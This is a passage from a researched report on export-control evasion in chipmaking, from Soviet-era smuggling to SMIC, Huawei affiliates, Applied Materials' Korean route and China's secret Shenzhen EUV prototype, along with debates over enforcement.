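Courts convicted Maluta and Tittel in 1981, but British police did not arrest Bruchhausen until May 1985, in London. American prosecutors tried him for wire fraud, probably because many countries did not extradite people for export offences. In 1987 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him $15,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc*. The next year he tried to escape from prison by helicopter. In 1992 an appeals court threw out the conviction. Judge Canby reasoned that the manufacturers had received the full price for their goods, and that their interest in where the goods went afterwards was not "property"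 under the fraud law.

### East Germany's megabit chip

The network also sold three of the Fairchild test systems to Günther Forgber in East Germany. Forgber's trading firm worked with Commercial Coordination, the state organisation that Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski ran to earn hard currency and get embargoed goods. Schalck-Golodkowski was also an officer of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, whose science and technology branch collected Western designs and documents. The Department of Defense ranked the East German services among the most successful in the Soviet bloc at getting controlled products.

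From 1977 the East German leadership made chips a national priority, and in the second half of the 1980s it concentrated on a one-megabit memory chip. Engineers in Dresden developed it under Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics manufacturer that also made some lithography equipment. In September 1988 the head of Zeiss presented the first samples to Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader. By then, Japanese companies had been mass-producing chips of this capacity for about two years.

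The East German chip never got past pilot production. Published histories often put the cost of the microelectronics programme in those years at around 14 billion marks. In October 1989 Gerhard Schürer, the country's chief planner, told the leadership that its chips cost several times as much to make as foreign ones, and that using and exporting them required subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year. The historian Kristie Macrakis argues in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008) that the Stasi put too much faith in secrets to solve problems.

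### Why the lag persisted

The smuggled equipment helped Soviet chipmaking. The Department of Defense estimated that the West's overall lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of the change to the equipment. At Bruchhausen's trial, the prosecutor, William Fahey, told reporters that a smuggled plant had raised the share of working chips in Soviet production from 10 percent to 70 or 80 percent. Fahey had reason to exaggerate the harm, and the press report gives no source for his figures.

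But the Soviets did not catch up. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, an undated analysis, concluded that the lag in microelectronics was holding back Soviet computers and that the bureaucracy was unlikely to fix the causes soon.

Lack of servicing was one cause. Baker told the senators that very good engineers could keep the smuggled equipment running for a while, but that after some time half the machines would have failed. He expected that the Soviets were already looking for parts for their high-pressure oxidation systems, which grow an insulating layer on the wafer. Only a few companies, all in the West, made these, and Baker wanted the government to warn each one to watch for suspicious orders. The Soviets had some protection, because they had bought spare machines and some smugglers set up and serviced the equipment they delivered.

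Materials were another weakness. The Soviets bought hundreds of tons of foreign silicon, probably because their own was poor or scarce. The Department of Defense expected them to seek the purest Western grades next, for more advanced chips. But while the imports continued, poor domestic silicon cannot explain much of the lag.

Baker thought the main problem was the workforce. He had toured American chip factories, where he found the workers "as close to fanatical" about care and precision, and he saw nothing in the Soviet system that would motivate people to work like that. Soviet universities also had too few machines for students to practise on. Customers often gain this kind of tacit knowledge from a toolmaker's engineers, but the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, another undated analysis, says that Soviet officials discouraged production managers from dealing with foreign suppliers in person,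 which often led to improper installation. This probably hurt military chip plants less than civilian ones, because defence projects usually got special treatment.

The economic system made these problems worse. Soviet factories had to meet quantity targets, and Baker said that some kept making obsolete products because the plan required it, even when they knew how to make better ones. With enough effort the Soviets could produce a few of almost anything, but they struggled to make large numbers to a consistent standard, which is a chip factory's main task.

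Soviet engineers based most of their chips on Western originals, and their version of Intel's 8080A processor even kept the American part number. Copying also had limits, because an engineer who copies a finished chip starts years after its designers did. The Department of Defense expected the gap with the West to widen again as chips became too complex to copy easily.

East Germany helps test these explanations. It had a skilled workforce and a leading optics company, and by 1988 it could make working samples of a fairly modern chip, but not cheaply or in quantity. That suggests that organisation and scale mattered more than any single missing tool. A Japanese chipmaker sold to the whole world and could spread its costs over millions of chips, while East Germany produced mainly for itself and its allies.

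Equipping a fab covertly is much harder today, even for a state that wants chips badly enough to accept the high cost, as the Soviet military did. The Micralign that Maluta tried to buy cost about $150,000, and the Soviets could afford to buy four machines at a time and use two for parts. An EUV machine costs more than a thousand times as much, and its only maker expects to install and maintain it. The covert buying would also have to continue after the machines arrived, because a fab keeps using up gases, chemicals and parts.

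## SMIC and Huawei: restricted tools through subsidiaries and affiliates

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The Chinese state owns part of it, and its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. For most of its history, SMIC did not need to smuggle tools. Between 2016 and 2020 it bought 180 tools from Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, and most of them required no export licence. These figures come from *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, a settlement document from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

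On 25 September 2020 BIS wrote to Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell SMIC certain equipment, because the Chinese military might use it. On 18 December BIS put SMIC and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, citing SMIC's dealings with China's military industry. After that, suppliers needed a licence to sell the listed companies anything under US jurisdiction, even a pressure gauge. SMIC kept the machines it already had, and many are still running.

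### Applied Materials and the Korean route

The largest penalty over SMIC so far concerned ion implanters. Applied Materials built the main parts of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them straight to SMIC in boxes marked with SMIC's name. An outer enclosure and a unit for automation and safety came separately from Singapore.

In spring 2020 the company's trade compliance staff expected restrictions on SMIC and began planning what they called a "dual-build" process. After SMIC ordered an implanter, workers in Gloucester would build part of it and send the unfinished modules, with nearly all the remaining parts, to a subsidiary's plant in South Korea that had mainly refurbished old machines. Staff there and a local contractor would finish the modules, test them and send them to China. Some modules needed no work and were only stored in Korea. The last unlicensed direct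 shipment left Gloucester four days before the September letter. The day after the letter, a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea.

Between March 2021 and June 2022, 54 implanters went to SMIC this way. BIS also counted two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, for a total of 56 violations involving about $126 million of equipment.

Applied Materials had also asked for licences to ship from Gloucester, but it was afraid to wait for the answers. SMIC's implanter orders were worth $112–150 million a year and its total business with Applied Materials more than $1 billion, and competitors were offering SMIC immediate delivery. SMIC's managers also pressed the company, saying that the missing implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of their Beijing fabs.

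Applied Materials thought the detour was legal because it believed the work in Korea made the implanters foreign goods. American rules usually cover a foreign-made product only if more than 25 percent of its value is controlled American content. The compliance staff decided whether the implanters counted as foreign by borrowing a test from customs law, "substantial transformation", and gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and the staff overrode the block by hand when an implanter passed their checklist.

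BIS rejected this reasoning. Substantial transformation is not part of the export regulations, and the 25 percent threshold applies only to foreign-made products that contain American parts. The implanters were American machines finished abroad, so they needed the same licence as before. Production began in the United States to fill an order from SMIC, and almost every part used in Korea, including the foreign ones, had come from Gloucester. BIS also pointed out that the company had set up the process for one restricted customer while everyone else's implanters still shipped from Gloucester.

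BIS called the company's view a misunderstanding. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the case as "active evasion". Both descriptions can be true, because Applied Materials clearly meant to keep supplying a customer the government was trying to cut off, and it seems to have believed it had found a lawful way to do so. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. In February 2026 the company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods. This was the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty BIS had ever imposed.

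A more thorough move abroad might have been legal. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Lam Research could not export a particular etch chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab. Lam could legally sell the same chamber from its Malaysian factory, even to a buyer on the Entity List, if no American took part. The United States closed much of this loophole in December 2024 with its rule on foreign-made tools, which exempts 33 allied countries. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff think the Applied Materials order still leaves unclear how the government will treat goods that a company assembles abroad from American parts.

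### How the shipments came to light

The first public sign came in October 2022, three months after the last attempted shipment, when Applied Materials disclosed in a company filing that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had demanded information about shipments to customers in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023). A year later, *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* (Freifeld, 2023), a Reuters report based on three anonymous sources, revealed that the case was about SMIC. The government sent the company further subpoenas until at least May 2024, according to Silicon UK's *US Extends Probe Into Applied Materials Over Alleged China Shipments*.

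It is unclear what first alerted the investigators. BIS knew from the licence applications that SMIC wanted implanters, but apparently not that it was already getting them. Once investigators asked, they found plenty of evidence, because managers had discussed the plan in ordinary emails. MKS's sales group in Shanghai had invented customers and kept two sets of books. At Applied Materials, nobody seems to have hidden who the customer was, yet the shipments continued for more than a year.

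### Gauges and brushes from local suppliers

Exyte, a German company, designs and builds fabs for chipmakers. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its Shanghai subsidiary arranged for local Chinese suppliers to deliver 884 items to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, which was building a fab. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the goods were worth about $2.85 million. Nearly all of them were flowmeters and pressure transmitters, which are too ordinary to be on any control list. Exyte's subsidiary knew who the customer was but did not realise that American law applied when a distributor in China sold American goods to a buyer in China.

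Exyte discovered the problem itself and reported it, but BIS still fined it $1.5 million. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke present the fine as a warning to other exporters. It could also discourage them from reporting violations, although reporting probably did reduce Exyte's penalty, since Exyte paid about half the value of its goods and Applied Materials paid double the value of its goods.

Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian firm, sold SMIC about $400,000 of soft brushes for cleaning wafers. Most of the brushes seem to have gone through distributors, but Coastal sent some to SMIC directly. The sales ran from May 2021 to May 2024, according to Arnold & Porter (2026), and BIS set a penalty of $1.7 million and suspended at least part of it. Coastal had no written export policy. After BIS made enquiries, a senior executive said the company had not known the sales were illegal.

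Nearly all of BIS's chip cases in early 2026 involved SMIC, according to the risk-intelligence firm Kharon (2026). Fisher-Owens, a trade lawyer Kharon interviewed, attributed some of them to ignorance of the law and others to a misreading of how far it extends. Investigators did not describe a front company or a false end-user certificate in any of the three cases here. That makes them very different from the centrifuge cases, in which buyers usually needed to hide the customer's name.

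### The fab next door

SMIC and Huawei have also obtained restricted tools through subsidiaries and affiliates, which may not break any rule at the time of sale. Huawei, a Chinese technology company that designs phones and AI chips, is on the Entity List too. But the list names particular companies and sites, and a company that is not on it can buy most Western tools.

Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One fab is on the Entity List and works on advanced chips, including AI chips. The other officially runs older processes and could import nearly any tool except the few that the United States bans for all of China. Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings are in practice a single fab, so the listed half can use whatever the unlisted half buys.

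This inference rests on the layout, and nobody has published evidence of which wafers cross the bridge. Chipmakers elsewhere also link neighbouring buildings for efficiency, but it would be odd to build an expensive automated link between two production lines that share nothing. If the inference is right, the tool stays in the building named on the paperwork and the wafers travel to it, so customs has nothing to intercept.

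Huawei is said to do something similar on a larger scale. According to SemiAnalysis, it controls a network of chipmakers through acquisitions and start-ups, with heavy state support. One of them, Pengjin High-Tech, says it makes chips from gallium nitride, a material used mostly in power and radio electronics. It was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. Another, Pensun, was building next to an SMIC fab. Neither company was on the list in October 2024. SemiAnalysis also thinks a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab. This is harder with machines that their makers expect to install and service, though less so if a Chinese crew can do the work.

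Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools. More than half of the money would go to American companies. The estimate depends on which companies count as Huawei's, and Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls, acknowledge that their chart of the corporate family is incomplete.

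A year later, McGuire gave Congress a list of companies he thought belonged on the Entity List, which still included Huawei affiliates across the street from listed fabs. It also included GTX Semiconductor, which he called a "cut out" created to get round the restrictions on its listed parent, and three newer SMIC sites, in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which officially work at 28 nanometres but which he believed were going well beyond that. McGuire advocates stricter rules, and no court has tested his accusations.

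Iraq's secret stake in H+H Metalform worked in a similar way, since the name on the export form belonged to a real manufacturer. But because H+H was in Germany, prosecutors there could eventually examine its records, which American investigators cannot do in Shenzhen.

### The Hua Hong order

In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters to at least a handful of toolmakers, reportedly including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, telling them to halt certain shipments to two sites of Hua Hong. Hua Hong is China's second-largest chipmaker and was not yet making advanced chips in quantity. Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026) cites people familiar with the letters. Such letters bind their recipients immediately, without a new regulation. BIS had used the same kind of letter to restrict sales to SMIC in 2020.

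The first site, Fab 6 in Shanghai, makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, according to the website of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business. Reuters' sources said Huali had been developing a 7-nanometre process there since 2025 with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed company, and planned to make a few thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei was planning to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. The second site, 8a, is not listed on Huali's website and is believed to be under construction. It is the closest to a hidden fab of any of these cases, but American officials knew about it before it was finished.

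The order came late for Fab 6. The letters went out five months after McGuire told Congress, in November 2025, that Huali was developing a 7-nanometre process and was not on the Entity List. Any tools Huali bought before then were probably bought lawfully. McGuire welcomed the order but said it would have no effect unless it also stopped shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Reuters noted that Hua Hong might replace American machines with machines from China or other countries.

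### What China bought legally

The proven violations are all tiny compared with China's ordinary purchases. According to McGuire, in 2024 the three big American toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. These sales total at least $37 billion, and China accounted for roughly 40 percent of each big toolmaker's revenue.

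| Purchases | Period | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese purchases from the five big toolmakers | 2024 | Over $37 billion | Mostly lawful |
| Foreign tools for Huawei's network, as SemiAnalysis estimates | 2024 | $7.3 billion | Disputed, much of it probably lawful at the time |
| Applied Materials' implanters for SMIC | 2020–22 | $126 million | Illegal |
| Exyte's gauges and other parts for SMIC | 2021–22 | $2.85 million | Illegal |
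| Coastal's brushes for SMIC | 2021–24 | $0.4 million | Illegal |

The implanter sales, spread over almost two years, were worth about a third of one percent of what China bought from the five companies in 2024 alone. Investigators have surely missed some violations, but they would have to have missed a great many for violations to make up more than a small share of China's purchases.

China also bought equipment ahead of expected restrictions. In 2021 and 2022 it bought 15 to 20 immersion lithography machines a year from ASML. These are the most advanced type short of EUV. In 2024 it bought 90, or 70 percent of ASML's sales of that type. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with machines of this generation. China has been unable to get EUV machines and has been trying in secret to build its own.

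Five fabs that were under full American controls by late 2025 were among the top thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. This three-year figure may include lawful sales made before the United States restricted a fab, though McGuire presents it as a scandal. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which faced looser rules, more than tripled their revenue from customers that American firms could not sell to, while their total sales to China grew by half.

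This evasion differs from Khan's and Bruchhausen's because SMIC's fabs are well known, and the issue is which machines may go into which building. Buyers can often get what they want before a restriction takes effect, or through a related company that the restriction does not cover. They also have the support of a powerful state. Pakistan protected Khan's buyers mainly by denying what they were doing, whereas China finances its chipmakers openly and defends them in trade talks. China has also told its businesses to ignore some US sanctions, originally in a dispute over oil refineries. Fisher-Owens expects this to make Chinese distributors less willing to tell Western suppliers who their customers are, which is the information Exyte and Coastal would have needed to stay within the law.

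### Weak enforcement or weak rules

Some critics mainly blame BIS. The agency seems to have been less active between early 2025 and mid-2026 than in the previous four years, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026), which mentions heavy staff turnover, a long government shutdown and slower licensing. In July 2026 Politico quoted former officials who accused BIS of delay and paralysis that might let thousands of advanced chips reach China. The White House defended the official in charge and said the anonymous complaints only proved that he could make decisions, according to TechNews' *美媒：美監管機構未盡責，數千高階晶片恐流向北京* (2026). BIS's enforcement chief, David Peters, has pointed to the fines on Exyte and Applied Materials and to a proposed 123 percent budget increase, according to IANS's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* (2026).

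The SMIC cases partly support the critics. Coastal's sales went on for three years. Exyte and Coastal needed someone to explain the rules, yet the government has slowed its training and outreach while raising fines, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). Slow licensing was also part of why Applied Materials turned to Korea. But better enforcement would have recovered only the small sums in the lower half of the table. The most prominent new prosecution of the autumn concerned servers rather than tools. In October 2026 prosecutors charged a Californian businessman with smuggling more than $300 million of servers with AI chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

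Patel and colleagues think the rules themselves are the larger problem. So does McGuire, who also wants more money for enforcement. Listing companies by name encourages the creation of new, unlisted ones. Patel and colleagues would treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a tool is used once it is in the country. McGuire would ban the sale to China of every tool that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, the size that all advanced fabs use. An exporter or customs officer would then need to know only what the machine is and which country it is going to.

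The rules explain much more of the money, and also why enforcement is so difficult. If SMIC uses an unlisted building's tools to process a listed building's wafers, it may well be violating existing end-use limits, but American officials cannot go in and check, and adding investigators in Washington would not change that.

Supporters of a country-wide ban tend to play down its costs. Some members of Congress have warned that toolmakers could enter a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues reply that the companies' revenues and margins held up or rose during the first two years of controls. By their own account, though, this was mainly because sales to China boomed, so those years are weak evidence of what would happen if the sales stopped. Their better evidence is a remark by Applied Materials' finance chief that tools barred from China would go to fabs elsewhere. A ban by the United States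 alone would also shift business to ASML and Tokyo Electron, so both proposals would extend American authority to allied firms unless their governments adopted matching rules. American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rule, so controls on sales from abroad seem to work where they apply.

In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own at least half of. The rule would have covered many formal subsidiaries, though not a neighbouring fab that belongs to a friendly state fund. BIS suspended the rule about six weeks later, during a trade truce with China, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). On the day the earlier suspension was due to end, China announced that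 it would keep its own export controls on 16 American organisations on hold for another two months, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. American officials therefore know about the gap and have been using it as a bargaining chip.

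## Shenzhen: a secret lithography machine built partly from used parts

China could not get an EUV machine by buying through subsidiaries, because the Dutch ban covers every customer in the country, so it set out to build one. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

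The account rests mainly on two anonymous sources who knew the project. A few other people confirmed particular details, and Reuters supported parts of the story with policy documents, patent filings and auction listings. Neither the Chinese government nor Huawei, which the sources said was coordinating the work, responded to Reuters. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, dismissed the story as Western unease but did not deny that the laboratory existed, as Asia Times pointed out.

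In September 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on machines that use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). His statement confirms the goal of building EUV machines but not the existence of the laboratory.

### Former ASML engineers under false names

One Chinese engineer who had spent years at ASML received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Recruiters preferred Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, because they still knew the technology but had fewer professional constraints. The sources told Reuters that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these veterans.

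In 2019, China started a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that began at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Two ASML employees still working in the Netherlands said Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

Part of China's EUV research is public. Lin Nan, who worked on light sources at ASML, left in 2021 for an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. He publishes under his own name, and Asia Times found no public sign linking him to the Shenzhen project.

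ASML can do little to stop its former staff from taking such jobs. European privacy law limits its ability to track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters. ASML also disclosed in its 2022 annual report that a former employee in China had misappropriated technical data, but nobody has publicly linked that case to Shenzhen.

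### The second-hand parts

An EUV machine fires lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. A series of extremely precise mirrors directs the light onto the wafer. The Shenzhen team could not make its machine as small as ASML's, which is about the size of a school bus, and built one many times larger to get more power. It fills nearly an entire factory floor.

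Reuters' sources said the team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought second-hand parts made by ASML's suppliers, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype also contained export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment.

Much of this market is open. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and an auction site owned by Alibaba listed older ASML lithography machines in China as late as October 2025. These were presumably DUV machines, because ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. But about 100 recent graduates in the project were taking apart components from both DUV and EUV machines, and Reuters did not explain where the EUV components came from. Each graduate worked at a desk with its own camera, and anyone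 who successfully put a part back together received a bonus.

The team has struggled most with the optics. It could not get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, and the sources named this as the main reason the prototype lags behind. An institute in Changchun fed the light into a Chinese optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

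### Did China also get a whole machine?

Bloomberg reported in June that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had asked ASML's leaders in April 2026, four months after the Reuters story, whether one of their EUV machines had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

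ASML also circulated a document in Washington giving a count of 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. The company said that customers could not move a machine without its help and that it could detect any loss of connection. Senior officials were not persuaded. They said ASML had exported EUV-specific equipment to China, but they would not provide documents and did not say they could prove that a machine was running there, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*.

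ASML's count is good evidence that no complete EUV machine has gone missing, since the machines are too big and too dependent on ASML's engineers to vanish easily. It is much weaker evidence that no parts have been diverted, because ASML's denial covers what it shipped, not what a dealer or former customer may have resold, and a decommissioned machine can be broken up. If the American officials have evidence, it may concern components that ended up in a project like the one in Shenzhen.

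*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a complete machine could help China develop components faster and reveal some design choices. But it could not show China how to make thousands of interdependent processes work together, or provide the supplier relationships and maintenance skills that ASML built up over decades. This is largely what happened to the Soviet Union, which owned Western tools and still lagged. The argument applies less strongly to China, because the Shenzhen team includes people who did some of this work at ASML.

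### Chinese lithography in late 2026

No published report up to early December 2026 describes a working chip from the Shenzhen machine. The most visible EUV news of the autumn came from Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, which showed a prototype light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. The source produces 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Asia Times put the output of ASML's light source at close to 600 watts and that of another Chinese source, developed in Harbin, at around 100 watts. Langdao Silex expects to take three to five years to commercialise its source, which is only one part of a lithography machine.

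Outside experts are more pessimistic than Reuters' sources. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, recalled that China made a stir a few years ago with a DUV machine that Ahn has yet to hear of in mass production. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, had told Reuters that the project was feasible and only its timing was in question. China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV works. Both views could be right if China makes a few working chips in 2030 but takes years longer to build a machine that a fab could rely on.

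China has made more progress with DUV. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun producing immersion machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, of plans for about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Chinese chipmakers bought 90 such machines from ASML in 2024. Aishengna's machine still needs testing and is far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts noted that yield, accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers are what matter in a fab.

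The Chinese DUV effort also seems to depend on foreign parts. SMIC and Huawei are testing a machine that was developed with help from Yuliangsheng, whose teams Aishengna has absorbed. It uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes this to a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the matter. The most likely source of the lenses is used ASML machines. If so, each new Chinese machine would need the lens from a used ASML one, and making 20 machines a year would soon become hard to sustain without a Chinese-made replacement lens.

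### What governments have done

One prominent China watcher called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters that the Netherlands was working on rules that would make "knowledge institutions" screen their staff. Such rules seem unlikely to stop an engineer who has already retired from ASML.

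Washington's main response to China's progress in lithography is the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to tighten their controls or face American restrictions on their companies' tools. By late November 2026 supporters had attached it to the Senate's defence bill. *Lithography War* (2026), a pseudonymous essay by @lithos_graphein, says the act would ban the sale of all immersion machines to China and that the Senate version would also stop their servicing. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk.

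The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), a Global Times article citing Bloomberg and Reuters.

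ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. The bill's servicing provision probably matters most here. @lithos_graphein cites an estimate of 350 advanced lithography machines already running in China. If ASML had to stop servicing them, their owners would need spare parts from elsewhere, which would increase demand for the kind of salvaging and copying that the Shenzhen team does.

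### Compared with Khan's route

| | Khan and Pakistan | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Blueprints that Khan copied, and his own experience | The knowledge of a team of former ASML staff, plus dismantled components |
| Suppliers | Contacts for nearly 100 firms | ASML's suppliers, of which Zeiss sells lithography optics to nobody else |
| Parts | Mostly new, often in thousands, through embassies, traders and front companies | Partly second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries |
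| From a running machine to useful output | About five years, by Khan's dates | Three to five years expected |

Khan needed the blueprints he copied, but Reuters did not report any stolen drawings in the Shenzhen project. The project hired several specialists, who brought their tacit knowledge with them, so it looks more like Iraq's use of the three German centrifuge experts. Such knowledge is harder to protect than documents, because a retired engineer does not break export rules by remembering how a machine works, although he may break a contract by talking about it.

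Khan's supplier list was so useful because many of the firms on it would sell to Pakistan. A similar list from ASML would be less useful. The Shenzhen engineers know who makes the best mirrors, but that company sells them only to ASML, so the engineers have had to look for used parts and Chinese substitutes.

Used parts are good enough for a prototype, which needs only one set, and they let engineers study what they cannot buy. But they are a poor basis for making many machines. Pakistan could order 6,200 steel tubes from one Dutch factory, but old EUV machines cannot provide a steady supply of mirrors, because ASML counts only 26 that have been decommissioned.

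The similar time gaps in the table are misleading because the remaining work differs. When Pakistan first enriched uranium, it had a working centrifuge and mostly needed to run more copies of it together. The Shenzhen prototype still has to become a far better machine. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for working chips from the prototype, not for production. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but chips made on its EUV machines didn't go on sale until 2019, after billions of euros in spending.

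### How the secret came out

Employees on Huawei's chip teams often slept at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited access to phones. No team knew what the others were doing. Even so, at least two people who knew about the prototype talked to Reuters, months after it started running. Nothing in published accounts suggests that purchases for the prototype revealed its existence. The American claims about exported EUV equipment became public only in 2026, and officials have not shown their evidence.

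An earlier sign came in March 2025, when Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing an EUV machine at a factory in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, according to Asia Times. Those reports named the Changchun institute as responsible for the optics, so they may describe the same project. If so, word got out within a few months of the machine's completion, but in April ASML's chief executive still said that China would need "many, many years". China announces so many chip breakthroughs that an accurate report is easy to ignore.

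The sources probably spoke without permission, since a planted story would hardly have cast doubt on the government's target date or described how the project got round Japanese export controls. But officials may have wanted the story told. Ahn thinks China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their controls are pointless.

The case gives only a rough idea of how long such a project can stay hidden. The national effort behind it began about six years before the Reuters story, but nobody has published when the laboratory opened. Aishengna, with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) in registered capital, attracted almost no attention for nearly three years after its founding in 2023. It has no website, and Potkin identified its role through a single source.

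These also measure how long the public did not know. Governments may have known earlier and kept quiet, as the British and Americans did about Khan's sales to Libya. Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting employees of Western technology companies, but it did not publicly mention a laboratory.

China also had less to lose from exposure than a state breaking an AI agreement would. No treaty barred it from building a lithography machine, and its leaders had announced their goal of making chips without foreign help. The false names probably served mainly to protect the recruits and the supply of parts. A state secretly breaking a treaty would take more precautions, but its employees might also feel a stronger duty to report the violation.

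The Shenzhen project was one machine in a laboratory, with no production line. It is known only because somebody talked, so any similar project whose members all kept quiet would be missing from the record.

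## South Korea and Russia: the gases, chemicals and spare parts a fab keeps buying

The Shenzhen team needed parts for a single machine, but a working fab needs deliveries for as long as it runs. A finished centrifuge hall needs less: electricity, replacements for broken machines and worn gauges, and uranium hexafluoride, which the state can make itself. In a fab, almost every step uses something up. Lithography consumes a light-sensitive liquid, etching consumes corrosive gases, and cleaning machines wash each wafer many times in acid and very pure water. The tools also wear out, partly because the charged gas that etches the wafer erodes the chamber too.

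Switching brands is slow because engineers tune each step to one supplier's product. They may not learn that a new product has spoiled the wafers until they test the chips weeks later.

### What a fab uses up

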